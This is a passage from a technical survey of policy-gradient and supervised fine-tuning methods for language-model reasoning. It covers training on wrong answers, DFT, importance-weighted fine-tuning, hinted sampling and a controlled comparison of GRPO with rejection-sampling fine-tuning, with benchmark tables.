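Chen and colleagues treat this expression as a second model that shares all its parameters with π. They fit π to the correct answers and the second model to the wrong ones. The second model can give a wrong answer more probability only if π gives that answer less, so fitting the second model to wrong answers makes π less likely to produce them.

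The gain from lowering a wrong answer's probability is now limited. In the four-action example, cutting the policy's probability of C to zero raises C's log-probability under the second model by log(1/0.6), or about 0.51. With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, fitting the wrong answers alone leads to π₊, which gives A a probability of 0.25 and B 0.75. Filtered cloning reaches the same policy when it fits the correct answers fully.

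At the old policy, NFT weights the gradient of log π by 1 for a correct answer and by −p/(1 − p) for a wrong one. Multiplying both weights by √((1 − p)/p) gives GRPO's weights. GRPO's first step on each batch is therefore a step of maximum-likelihood training on both correct and wrong answers, and NFT and GRPO differ only on later steps. In experiments on mathematics with Qwen models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, NFT clearly beat fine-tuning on correct answers alone and matched or beat GRPO.

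Zhai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by treating training as classification. They label each answer with its verdict and train the model to separate correct answers from wrong ones, scoring each answer by how much its average log-probability per token has risen since sampling. Before the policy is updated, every score is zero, so the classifier gives each answer an even chance of being correct. The standard two-class loss then gives every correct answer the same positive weight and every wrong answer the same negative weight, as in Samineni and colleagues' equal weighting.

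This loss limits the weight on any answer, so it does not need clipping. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 50.4% over six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.1% with GRPO. A version in which the answers in a group compete with one another reached 52.6%. GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole answers instead of tokens, reached 51.9%, so most of the improvement over GRPO does not require classification.

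GRPO gives all wrong answers to a prompt the same weight, however probable they are. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes a contrastive method, ConSPO, that pushes hardest against wrong answers with a high average log-probability per token. ConSPO averaged 44.4% on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 40.0% for GRPO and 42.8% for the best competing method. Its weights depend on more than whether each answer is correct, so it no longer maximises a function of the pass rate alone.

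### Training on wrong answers only

The most direct test of what wrong answers contribute is to train on them alone. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split training with a reward of +1 or −1 into two methods. One trains only on correct answers and raises their probability, and the other trains only on wrong answers and lowers theirs.

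The two halves have the objectives p and −(1 − p), which differ by a constant, so their exact gradients are identical. Any difference in results must come from finite samples, batch reuse, or details such as clipping and the optimiser.

The difference was large. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH data set, with eight answers per problem and several updates per batch. The table gives test results in per cent.

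| Method | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model trained only on mistakes nearly matched GRPO on a single attempt. Unlike GRPO, it also kept the untrained model's success rate on MATH when given 256 attempts per problem. Training on correct answers lowered that rate by almost six points. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are less reliable, because a ten-point difference is only three problems.

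Individual updates explain much of this. In the four-action example, a sample of the valid answer B lowers the score of A, which is also valid. A sample of the wrong answer C changes the scores of A, B, C and D by (0.1, 0.3, −0.6, 0.2). The scores of A, B and the wrong answer D all rise in proportion to their current probabilities. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer therefore moves that probability to the other answers the model already found likely, which works well if those answers are good.

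The two methods also differ once the model has solved a problem. Training on wrong answers stops because there are none left, while training on correct answers keeps raising the probability of whichever ones the model samples. These updates cancel on average but not in any particular run, and over time they tend to concentrate the policy on a few answers. Zhu and colleagues found that entropy stayed close to its original level when they trained only on wrong answers and dropped quickly when they trained only on correct ones.

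They also trained Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode, which lets it reason at length, switched off. Before this training, the model solved 94.5% of MATH problems in thinking mode. With thinking mode off, training on wrong answers brought it to 94.0% and GRPO to 93.9%. Training on correct answers brought no improvement, probably because it reinforced the short style the model was already using.

Weighted-REINFORCE, which Zhu and colleagues recommend, trains on both correct and wrong answers but gives correct ones a tenth of the weight. It did well for most numbers of attempts per problem. The model trained only on wrong answers began to get worse after hundreds of updates, while the one trained with Weighted-REINFORCE remained stable.

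Decugis and colleagues observed the same decline on programming problems and looked for its cause in the network's weights. When they gave wrong answers extra weight, the model learned quickly and kept its entropy high, but its reward and its success rate over 100 attempts later fell. The changes to the network had become concentrated along a single direction in its output layer. Correct programs resemble one another, while wrong ones fail in many unrelated ways, so the updates from wrong programs mostly cancel out, leaving a general push against tokens that do not belong in code. High entropy therefore did not guarantee that the model could still find different solutions.

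Lowering the probability of wrong answers can also directly hold back the probability of correct ones. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) measured how the log-probability of correct answers changed in two small models. Under GRPO it sometimes barely rose or fell, and training on correct answers alone raised it much more, though not in every case. The four-action example cannot show this effect, because each action has its own score. In a language model, a wrong solution may share most of its steps with a correct one, so making the wrong solution less likely also makes those steps less likely in the correct one.

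The Countdown results show a limit to learning from mistakes alone. The untrained models solved fewer than one puzzle in a thousand, and training only on wrong answers left them at 0.00%. At such a low pass rate, almost all the probability taken from one wrong answer goes to other wrong answers. The low starting score does not fully explain the failure, since the smaller model began just as low on GSM8K and still reached 55.27%. But on GSM8K it probably knew much of the arithmetic already and mainly had to drop a bad answer format, while on Countdown it had to learn a kind of search that it almost never carried out successfully.

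## Supervised fine-tuning on given answers, read as a policy gradient

The methods described so far mostly train a model on answers that it, or an earlier copy of it, produced. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses answers from elsewhere, such as a person or a stronger model. We can write its gradient as a policy gradient too, but only with an extra weight that grows as the model's probability of the given answer falls. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 change this weight or cancel it.

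### Cloning as a policy gradient with weight 1/π

Suppose the data contain one answer, y*, to a prompt x. The cloning gradient is ∇ log π(y*|x), which involves no sampling from the policy. To put sampling in, we sum over all possible answers y, keep only the term for y*, and multiply and divide by π(y|x):

∇ log π(y*|x) = Σ_y π(y|x) × ( 1[y = y*] / π(y|x) ) × ∇ log π(y|x)

Here 1[y = y*] is 1 if y is the given answer and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own answers, as in REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for exactly y* and an extra weight of 1/π(y*|x). Wu, Zhou and colleagues build on this identity in *On the Generalization of SFT*.

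If π(y*|x) is 0.001, the policy would write y* about once in 1,000 attempts, and the weight of 1,000 exactly makes up for that rarity.

In the four-action example, cloning a demonstration of A gives the gradient (0.9, −0.3, −0.4, −0.2). A reward of 1 for only A gives (0.09, −0.03, −0.04, −0.02), which has the same direction but a tenth of the length, because A has probability 0.1. Weighting by this probability changes only the step size when there is a single prompt, but with many prompts it also changes which prompts contribute most to the update. Cloning maximises the average of log π(y*|x), while the reward objective is the average of π(y*|x).

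Wu and colleagues' claim that the weight 1/π causes excessively large gradients and unstable training is doubtful, because ∇ log π equals ∇π/π, and ∇π usually shrinks about as fast as 1/π grows. For a softmax over free scores, the norm of the cloning gradient is at most √2, however unlikely the answer. Gradient estimates would be extremely noisy if they relied on sampling y* from the policy, but fine-tuning takes y* directly from the data. Cloning still pulls hardest on the answers to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

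### Why a demonstration is not a reward

The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any y*, including a wrong one. If the demonstrations come from a distribution q, the implied reward for an answer is q(y|x)/π(y|x), which is above 1 for answers the demonstrator gives more often than the policy does. This reward changes as the policy changes. Once π matches q, the reward is 1 for every answer and the expected gradient is zero, even if the demonstrator is often wrong, whereas a verifier would still give correct answers a higher reward.

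Demonstrations and verdicts also provide different information. As the section on VPR showed, a demonstration can teach an answer that the policy would almost never sample, but it gives no information about other answers, some of which a verifier might accept. Cloning also trains the model only on text the demonstrator wrote, which leads to the problem of unfamiliar states described in the section on DAgger.

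### Importance weights for curated data

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, consider training sets built by collecting answers from a source π_ref and keeping the good ones. If we treat the decision to keep an answer as a 0/1 reward, cloning the kept answers maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound comes from the same logarithmic inequality as reward-weighted regression, and it gets looser as the policy moves away from π_ref.

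Their example has two levers. The left lever pays 1 half the time, the right lever always pays 1, and π_ref pulls each equally often. After filtering, the data contain twice as many right pulls as left ones, so the cloned policy pulls right two thirds of the time. Its expected reward is 5/6, better than the original 3/4 but below the maximum of 1. Le Roux and colleagues describe the same limitation in language models, where training only on good answers keeps the policy close to its data source, so it soon needs new samples to improve further.

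The proposed remedy, importance-weighted fine-tuning (iw-SFT), multiplies each kept answer's log-probability by q/π_ref, where q is a recent copy of the model. If q equals the current policy, the gradient is exactly the policy gradient, estimated from old data. If each round fits the model fully and then copies it to q, the probability of pulling right rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and on towards 1. Reward-weighted regression would produce the same probabilities with fresh data in every round.

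Qin and Springenberg say that the weights recover information from the discarded failures. More precisely, the information comes from knowing π_ref. Suppose a different source had pulled the right-hand lever two thirds of the time and both levers always gave a reward. The filtered data would look the same, but there would be no reason to prefer either lever. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how often each source pulled each lever.

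Those frequencies were missing from the main language-model experiment. Qin and Springenberg trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 curated reasoning traces written by another model. They could not compute that other model's probabilities, so they used the Qwen model before fine-tuning as a stand-in for π_ref. They found that several models of similar size assigned similar likelihoods to the data, but the model that wrote the traces may not have done so. With this substitution, an answer's weight measures how much training has already raised its probability. The method then gives more weight to the examples the model learns fastest, which is different from correcting for where the data came from.

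iw-SFT still did well. Compared with published results for plain fine-tuning on the same traces, it raised accuracy from 56.7% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, from 94.4% to 94.8% on MATH-500 and from 60.6% to 64.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The AIME gain is only three problems.

In simulated robot tasks, Qin and Springenberg estimated π_ref by cloning all the recordings before filtering them, which is closer to the theory. They also used a score for each recording to sample better ones more often. With mixed-quality data, adding importance weights to this scheme raised the task score from 66.2 to 75.8 on Walker2d, but only from 84.9 to 85.0 on Hopper. With expert data, the weights made almost no difference.

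### DFT: maximising probability instead of log-probability

Wu and colleagues cancel the weight 1/π by multiplying the loss by π, treated as a constant when differentiating. The gradient becomes

π(y*|x) ∇ log π(y*|x) = ∇π(y*|x)

so training maximises the probability of the given answer instead of its logarithm. This is the reward objective with a reward of 1 for exactly y*.

Multiplying the gradient by the probability of the whole answer fails in practice. If each token of a 1,000-token answer has probability 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, which leaves almost no gradient. When Wu and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks hardly changed, from 15.9% to 15.8%.

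Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), instead multiplies each token's loss by that token's probability. This maximises the sum of the token probabilities, whereas the probability of the whole answer is their product. The sum is the expected number of tokens the model would get right if it sampled each one given the correct preceding text. DFT is therefore an exact policy gradient for a different task, in which each sampled token earns a separate reward and the states always come from the demonstrator's text.

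The table shows how hard each method pushes up a token's score in a softmax over free scores.

| Token probability | SFT, 1 − π | DFT, π(1 − π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

SFT concentrates on the tokens the model finds surprising. DFT nearly ignores very surprising tokens and pushes hardest where the model is undecided.

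Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of maths problems. They also ran iw-SFT for comparison. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on the five benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | iw-SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 18.2 |
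| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 39.6 | 37.2 |

DFT beat SFT on all five models. It also beat SFT at each of the four learning rates that Wu and colleagues tried on the smaller Qwen model, so a badly chosen learning rate for SFT does not explain the difference. iw-SFT beat SFT on four of the five models and beat DFT on one.

Part of the gain may come from making the model more decisive. Suppose we apply DFT to samples from the policy itself, with no filter. Cloning would have an expected gradient of zero, but DFT's is

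Σ_a π(a|s) ∇π(a|s) = ½ ∇ Σ_a π(a|s)²

which concentrates the policy on its most probable actions, right or wrong. In the four-action example this gradient is (−0.02, 0, 0.04, −0.02), so it raises the invalid action C. If we first discard the invalid samples, the gradient is (0, 0.06, −0.04, −0.02). All of the upward push goes to B and none to A, although both are valid.

Lowering the sampling temperature concentrates a policy in a similar way without any training. Wu and colleagues tested all their models at a temperature of 1, where a less concentrated policy makes more random errors. Tests at a low temperature would help show how much of DFT's lead reflects better reasoning.

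They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own answers, sampling four for each of 100,000 questions and keeping the roughly 140,000 correct ones. Plain rejection-sampling fine-tuning on these answers reached 24.0%, GRPO 32.0% and DFT 35.4%. DFT outperformed GRPO, an online method, while training on one fixed set of answers. But the calculation above suggests that some of its improvement over plain fine-tuning would have appeared even without a verifier.

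### The opposite change from MaxRL

MaxRL improves results by replacing the pass rate p with something close to log p, while DFT improves them by replacing log π with π. If a prompt has a single correct answer and that answer is a single token, p and π(y*|x) are the same number, so the two changes are opposites. This was the case in the ImageNet experiment in the section on MaxRL, where training on the logarithm worked but REINFORCE, which has DFT's objective in that setting, hardly learned from random initial weights.

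For long solutions, a low pass rate and a low token probability mean different things. A low pass rate means the model rarely finds any correct solution. A token may be improbable because the model lacks a fact, because the demonstration contains a mistake, or because the demonstrator preferred another wording. Suppose the model would continue with "So" with probability 0.90 and with "Thus" with probability 0.01, and the given solution has "Thus". The choice doesn't affect whether a verifier accepts the solution, so it need not affect p. SFT pushes "Thus" up with a strength of 0.99, and DFT with about 0.01. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens DFT left least probable were mostly connecting words and punctuation.

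MaxRL also sets its extra weight per prompt and applies it only to answers that the model wrote and a verifier accepted. It weights every token in an answer equally, so it can emphasise hard problems without emphasising unusual phrasing.

If this account is right, SFT's logarithmic objective should do better than DFT's where improbable tokens carry new and correct information. Wu and colleagues found this on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from search-engine users, where SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. DFT's advantage should also be smaller on better demonstrations. On a maths data set with higher-quality solutions, DFT's lead over SFT for the smaller Qwen model fell from 13.6 points to 9.0. This comparison is weaker evidence because the second run also made three passes over the data instead of one.

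Differences in data and task can therefore explain much of how both changes help. They may not explain all of it, because the two sets of experiments also used different sampling temperatures and numbers of samples.

### Anchors, clipping and groups

DFT gives more weight to tokens as they become more probable, so it can keep reinforcing the same part of the data. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) analyse the whole-answer version of DFT and prove that it gives a tighter bound on expected reward than SFT does. They also argue that nothing stops the policy from drifting away from its starting point, which loosens the bound again. Their method, ASFT, adds a penalty of 0.05 times KL(π_base‖π), where π_base is the original model. Apart from a constant, KL(π_base‖π) is the loss for cloning the original model's next-token probabilities, so ASFT imitates both the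 demonstrator and the original model.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent after training on 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The medical tests used LLaMA-2-7B and the maths tests Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Medical, 10k | Medical, 100k | Maths, 10k | Maths, 100k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| SFT | 33.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 31.0 | 31.9 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
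| DFT | 29.2 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

With little medical data, DFT did worse than the untrained model, as it had on Natural Questions. With ten times as much data it did better than SFT, so the rule that the logarithm works better on factual tasks has exceptions. The KL penalty helped only when combined with DFT's weights. The medical questions are multiple-choice, and the untrained model was not far above chance, so part of ASFT's gain may come from the model learning to put knowledge it already had into the required form.

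*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) limits drift with PPO's clipping instead. The method, PSFT, gives every token in the data an advantage of 1 and clips the ratio π/π_old. When π equals π_old, its gradient is the same as SFT's. Once a token's probability has risen 28% above its value under π_old, its gradient is zero until training updates π_old. At that limit, raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 would take about 25 updates of π_old.

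PSFT mainly protects what the model could already do. After training on long maths solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 48.0% on maths with SFT and 47.0% with PSFT. On seven tests outside maths, SFT lowered its average from 59.9% to 57.9%, while PSFT raised it to 61.3%. The difference was largest in instruction following, where the score fell from 73.9% to 54.4% with SFT but only to 73.0% with PSFT. Zhu, Xie and colleagues state that PSFT is not a policy gradient method, because it doesn't sample from the policy or optimise expected return.

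Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, also criticise SFT for relying on a single answer per question. For each question, they group one given answer with three from a stronger model and four from the model itself, score them all, and standardise the scores as GRPO does. They use DFT's weight for tokens below a probability threshold and the ordinary weight for the rest, which restores full-strength cloning for moderately likely tokens.

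They also compared the earlier methods, none of which they had developed. The table shows each method's average result over six maths benchmarks, in per cent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeekMath-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.5 | 48.3 | 36.6 |
| SFT | 46.8 | 53.6 | 40.0 |
| PSFT | 43.9 | 53.7 | 40.4 |
| ASFT | 43.6 | 58.5 | 36.7 |
| DFT | 49.7 | 56.8 | 40.8 |
| GRPO | 49.4 | 58.8 | 37.8 |
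| GFT | 54.9 | 61.8 | 41.3 |

DFT again beat SFT on all three models, but by only 0.8 to 3.2 points. ASFT beat DFT on one model and did worse than plain SFT on the other two. SFT came much closer to DFT here than in the tests by Wu and colleagues, who also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 NuminaMath examples. On AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, DFT led SFT by 19 points in their tests and by 5 in those of Gan and colleagues. On Minerva Math, DFT led by 8 points in the tests by Wu and colleagues and had no lead in those of Gan and colleagues. The untrained model's AMC score also differed, from 19.4% in the tests by Wu and colleagues to 30.2% in those of Gan and colleagues, so the evaluation settings matter about as much as the choice of method.

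GFT came first on average, but its groups include answers from a 72-billion-parameter model. Without those answers, it still reached 52.5% on the smaller Qwen model, so they explain only part of its lead there.

### Samples drawn with hints

Answers that a model writes with help fall between its own answers and somebody else's. On hard problems, developers often show the model part of a solution, let it finish, and then train it to give the same answer without the hint. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, call this enrichment.

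Let q be the distribution of answers with the hint and π the distribution without it. If we apply REINFORCE to the hinted answers with no correction, the expected update for a 0/1 reward r is

Σ_y q(y|x) r(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)

The expected uncorrected REINFORCE gradient is the hinted success rate times the average of ∇ log π over the hinted successes. For a single prompt, it therefore has the same direction as the gradient of fine-tuning on the hinted sampler's correct answers. The update imitates a different policy, even though the training code still contains a reward and a policy gradient.

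The update is also a policy gradient for π with the reward (q/π) r. If the hint makes the model write y* every time, q(y*|x) is 1 and the weight is 1/π(y*|x), as in the identity for SFT. Kim and Barke give an example with two correct answers. The first has probability 0.01 without the hint and 0.10 with it, and the second has probability 0.04 without the hint and 0.02 with it. A verifier gives both a reward of 1, but their effective rewards are 10 and 0.5.

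That distortion helps if the hint leads to good solutions the model would rarely find, but does harm if the hint favours mediocre ones. In a toy task by Kim and Barke, some sequences earn 1 and others 0.5, and the guide favours those that earn 0.5. Training without correction settled at a reward of 0.5, while training with the true gradient reached 1.

A guide that doubles the frequency of every success can still change the objective. It doubles the reward gradient but leaves any KL penalty unchanged, so the penalty's relative strength halves.

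### What importance correction restores and costs

Multiplying each hinted sample by π(y|x)/q(y|x) restores the expected policy gradient exactly, as long as q can produce every rewarded answer that π can. In the example with two correct answers, the hint makes the first ten times as frequent and the second half as frequent, so their weights are 1/10 and 2. The correction therefore removes the extra push towards the guide's solutions, leaving only a possible reduction in noise for answers that the hint makes more frequent.

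The noise increases for answers that the hint makes rarer. Kim and Barke built a case in which the best sequences have a probability of 0.62 under the policy and only 0.00003 under the guide. A batch of 16 almost never contains one, and when it does, that sample has a weight of about 20,000. More than 80% of the corrected runs with this batch size ended with an expected reward below 0.9. Every run on the policy's own samples did better than that, although the two methods have the same expected update at any given policy.

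Long answers make the problem worse, because the weight is a product over tokens. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens gives a total weight of about 21,000. If the ratio at each token has a variance of up to v, the upper bound on the variance of the average weight of N independent answers of length l is

( (1 + v)^l − 1 ) / N

which grows exponentially with length. Developers therefore often cap the weights or leave them out, and either choice brings back some of the imitation.

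Kim and Barke reduce the noise with sequential Monte Carlo. The model writes N answers in parallel, and the program updates each one's weight after every token. When the weights become too uneven, the program copies partial answers in proportion to their weights, drops others, and resets all weights to the average. With weights of 3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, the first answer gets three copies on average. The expected REINFORCE gradient stays correct. Under several assumptions, including that N grows with answer length, the bound on the variance grows only linearly. In a constructed test, ordinary correction had 1.13 times the variance of this method at 24 tokens and about 3,900 times at 128.

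They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on 500 maths problems, about 2% of which it initially solved per attempt. They compared GRPO without hints, with hints but no correction, and with both hints and the correction. Because GRPO standardises rewards within each group, the corrected version no longer follows the exact policy gradient.

Training without hints led for roughly the first 250 of 500 updates, and then both hinted versions overtook it. The corrected version's final lead on single attempts was small enough that it could be due to chance, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to +1.12 percentage points. The difference was clearer with many attempts per problem, where training without hints lowered the success rate below the untrained model's, while both hinted versions raised it. Kim and Barke attribute the decline to the policy reinforcing the few successes it already had, whereas the hints supplied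 solutions it would not otherwise have found.

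## A controlled comparison of GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning

RAFT++, which resamples from the latest model, scored within a point of GRPO on mathematics. Single-draw rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which takes less compute, samples from the starting model once and trains on the correct answers for several epochs. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared single-draw RFT with GRPO on the same prompts and with the same verifier, and GRPO scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher. Single-draw RFT breaks several conditions for equal gradients at once, so finding out which of them cause the gap requires other experiments.

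### The counting task and the three prompt sets

The task comes from *Learning from Less*, in which Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with GRPO on as few as 100 problems. Each problem specifies a range of integers and several steps for filtering and transforming them, and the answer is a single number. For example, a problem might be to count the integers from 1 to 100 that are both even and divisible by 3 (there are 16). Bauer and colleagues found that training on problems of mixed difficulty was up to five times as sample-efficient as training on easy ones. Chaudhry wanted to know whether RFT would benefit from the same data.

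Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the pretrained version of a 4-billion-parameter model, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The untrained model attempted each problem eight times. Chaudhry called a problem easy if at least six attempts were correct, medium if two to five were, and hard otherwise. There were three training sets:

- Easy: 100 easy problems.
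- Mixed: 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems.
- Curated: the 73 Mixed problems that the model solved at least once, but not every time, in its eight attempts.

The Curated set contains the prompts for which a GRPO group of eight responses would produce a nonzero gradient. If GRPO outperforms RFT only because it ignores the other prompts, removing them by hand should let RFT match it.

Each combination of method and prompt set had three runs with different random seeds. Before training, Chaudhry registered three hypotheses: mixed problems help both methods, curation lets RFT recover a substantial part of GRPO's lead, and GRPO still beats RFT on the curated prompts. A difference counted only if it exceeded twice the standard deviation between seeds on the main test and had the same sign on a second test with larger ranges and more steps.

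### Budgets and tuning

GRPO trained for 300 steps, sampling eight answers to each of eight prompts per step, for a total of 19,200 answers. It made one update per batch, or 300 in total, with no KL penalty. RFT sampled 192 answers per prompt from the untrained model, which also gave 19,200 for the Easy and Mixed sets but 14,016 for the 73 curated prompts. It kept the correct answers, removed exact duplicates, and made between 1,664 and 6,920 updates.

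Chaudhry tuned RFT but not GRPO. For each prompt set, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of epochs for RFT, 27 runs in all, and used the best one. GRPO used the settings of Bauer and colleagues with a plain 0/1 reward. This should favour RFT, though perhaps not by much, because Chaudhry chose the combinations by their scores on only 100 validation problems. These scores ranged from 57% to 67%, each with a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so the choice was partly luck.

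### GRPO's lead

The table gives test results in per cent. Greedy accuracy is measured by always choosing the most probable next token, and sampled accuracy by drawing answers at a temperature of 1. The last column covers only the first 100 test problems.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 42.5 | 98.0 |
| RFT, Easy | 65.9 | 53.5 | 94.0 |
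| RFT, Mixed | 69.6 | 54.4 | 96.3 |
| RFT, Curated | 66.9 | 51.2 | 95.3 |
| Iterated RFT, Curated | 70.1 | 58.5 | 96.7 |
| GRPO, Easy | 74.3 | 70.1 | 95.7 |
| GRPO, Mixed | 78.8 | 77.1 | 96.3 |
| GRPO, Curated | 77.8 | 76.3 | 96.7 |
| GRPO, Mixed, format reward | 63.7 | 60.3 | 94.0 |
| GRPO, Mixed, random reward | 47.7 | 33.6 | 91.0 |

GRPO's greedy accuracy was 10.9 points higher than RFT's on the curated prompts, 8.4 points higher on the easy ones and 9.2 points higher on the mixed ones. GRPO sampled more answers than RFT on the curated prompts, but both methods sampled the same number on the easy and mixed prompts. GRPO's lead was nearly as large there, so the extra answers probably explain little of its lead on the curated prompts. Chaudhry added the easy and mixed comparisons after seeing the test results.

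Most of GRPO's improvement was on hard test problems. GRPO training on the Mixed set raised accuracy on these from 29% to 58%, while none of the RFT versions reached 30%.

Yet the untrained model already solved 98 of the first 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts, and no trained model did better. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, since many answers are small integers. Still, GRPO mostly taught the model to solve reliably the problems it could already solve occasionally. RFT also had correct answers to imitate, since its 19,200 samples included at least one for 95 of the 100 Mixed prompts.

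GRPO-trained models wrote longer answers, and any answer that reached the 4,352-token limit scored zero. Even if we count every cut-off RFT answer as right and every cut-off GRPO answer as wrong, GRPO leads by 6.0 to 7.8 points on the main test. On the harder test, between 20% and 55% of GRPO's answers hit the limit, so its leads of 3.0 to 8.3 points there are difficult to interpret. When Chaudhry doubled the limit for the models trained on curated prompts, GRPO's lead grew to 15.0 points on the main test and 11.5 on the harder one, so the original limit had reduced GRPO's measured lead.

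The result still comes from one synthetic task and one model. RFT also barely changed greedy accuracy, so GRPO's lead over RFT is about the same as its lead over no training. A better version of RFT might improve accuracy much more.

### Rewards for format and random rewards

As a control, Chaudhry ran GRPO once with a reward for stating a final answer within the token limit, whether or not the answer was correct. Sampled accuracy rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than with any version of RFT. RFT's gain in sampled accuracy may therefore come largely from learning to stop and state an answer. The control also raised the GSM8K score from 88.0% to 93.2%, which is within the range of 92.7% to 93.3% for GRPO with the correctness reward. This supports the earlier suspicion that similar GSM8K scores are weak evidence that two training methods are equivalent.

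Another control rewarded answers at random. The expected update is then zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the gradient, but greedy accuracy fell by almost 20 points. The updates were pure noise, and AdamW probably made the damage worse because it rescales even weak gradients to steps of roughly normal size.

### Why curating prompts did not help RFT

Chaudhry predicted that curation would eliminate most of GRPO's 8.2-point lead over RFT trained on the Mixed set. Instead, RFT scored 2.7 points lower on the curated prompts.

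Chaudhry's choice of prompts may explain this. Chaudhry removed 7 easy prompts and 20 hard ones that had no correct answer in eight attempts. But RFT drew 192 answers per prompt and found a correct one for at least 15 of the hard prompts, so the filter removed some of the data RFT most needed.

The drop may not be real, because the two versions of RFT used different learning rates and repeating an evaluation on another machine changed accuracy by up to 2.3 points. Chaudhry concludes only that curation did not help.

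Curation changed GRPO's score by only 1.0 point. On the Mixed set, the share of groups with no gradient rose from under 30% at the start of training to between 61% and 70% at the end, so GRPO was already filtering the data itself.

The choice between easy and mixed problems mattered more. RFT did 3.7 points better on the Mixed set than on the Easy set, so the benefit of mixed difficulty is not specific to GRPO. GRPO gained 4.4 points, but its three runs on easy problems varied too much for the difference to meet the registered criterion.

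### How RFT and GRPO differed

The table lists the differences for the curated prompts. Iterated RFT, also added later, runs three rounds of RFT and samples new answers from the latest model before each round.

| | RFT | Iterated RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the model drew answers | 1 | 3 | 300 |
| Passes over each answer | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong answers | Discarded | Discarded | Negative weight |
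| Exact duplicates | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| Weight of a prompt | Number of correct answers | Number of correct answers | Depends on the mix of rewards in each group |
| Answers sampled | 14,016 | 14,016 | 19,200 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |

RFT satisfies the condition θ = θ_old only at its first update. After that, its samples come from an earlier version of the policy, so discarding wrong answers can change the expected direction of the update. Repeated passes over the samples move the policy towards the one that reward-weighted regression would produce if fitted fully.

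Removing duplicates changes what the model imitates. In the four-action example, a large batch of correct samples contains B three times as often as A. Without duplicates, the batch contains one of each, and a model fitted fully to it gives each a probability of 0.5. Removing duplicates probably matters little in Chaudhry's experiment, because a model rarely writes exactly the same long solution twice.

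How each method weights prompts probably matters more. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 yields 18 times as many correct answers as one with a pass rate of 0.05. Under GRPO with groups of eight, the expected sum of positive advantages is only about 1.8 times as large for the easier prompt. On the Mixed set, hard problems made up a third of the prompts but only 595 of the 7,961 answers that RFT kept. Chaudhry suggests that capping the number of answers per prompt might narrow the gap.

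Chaudhry's experiments isolate only one of these differences, the choice of prompts, and partly isolate another, resampling. Iterated RFT scored 70.1%, which is 3.2 points above single-draw RFT and 7.7 points below GRPO, so it closed about 30% of the gap between them. How much of that gain came from resampling is uncertain, because iterated RFT also made more updates (1,963 against 1,664) and trained on more correct answers (7,828 against 6,653). The remaining 7.7 points could come from GRPO's use of wrong answers, its much more frequent resampling, or differences in prompt weights, learning rate or number of passes.

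### How often the model needs new samples

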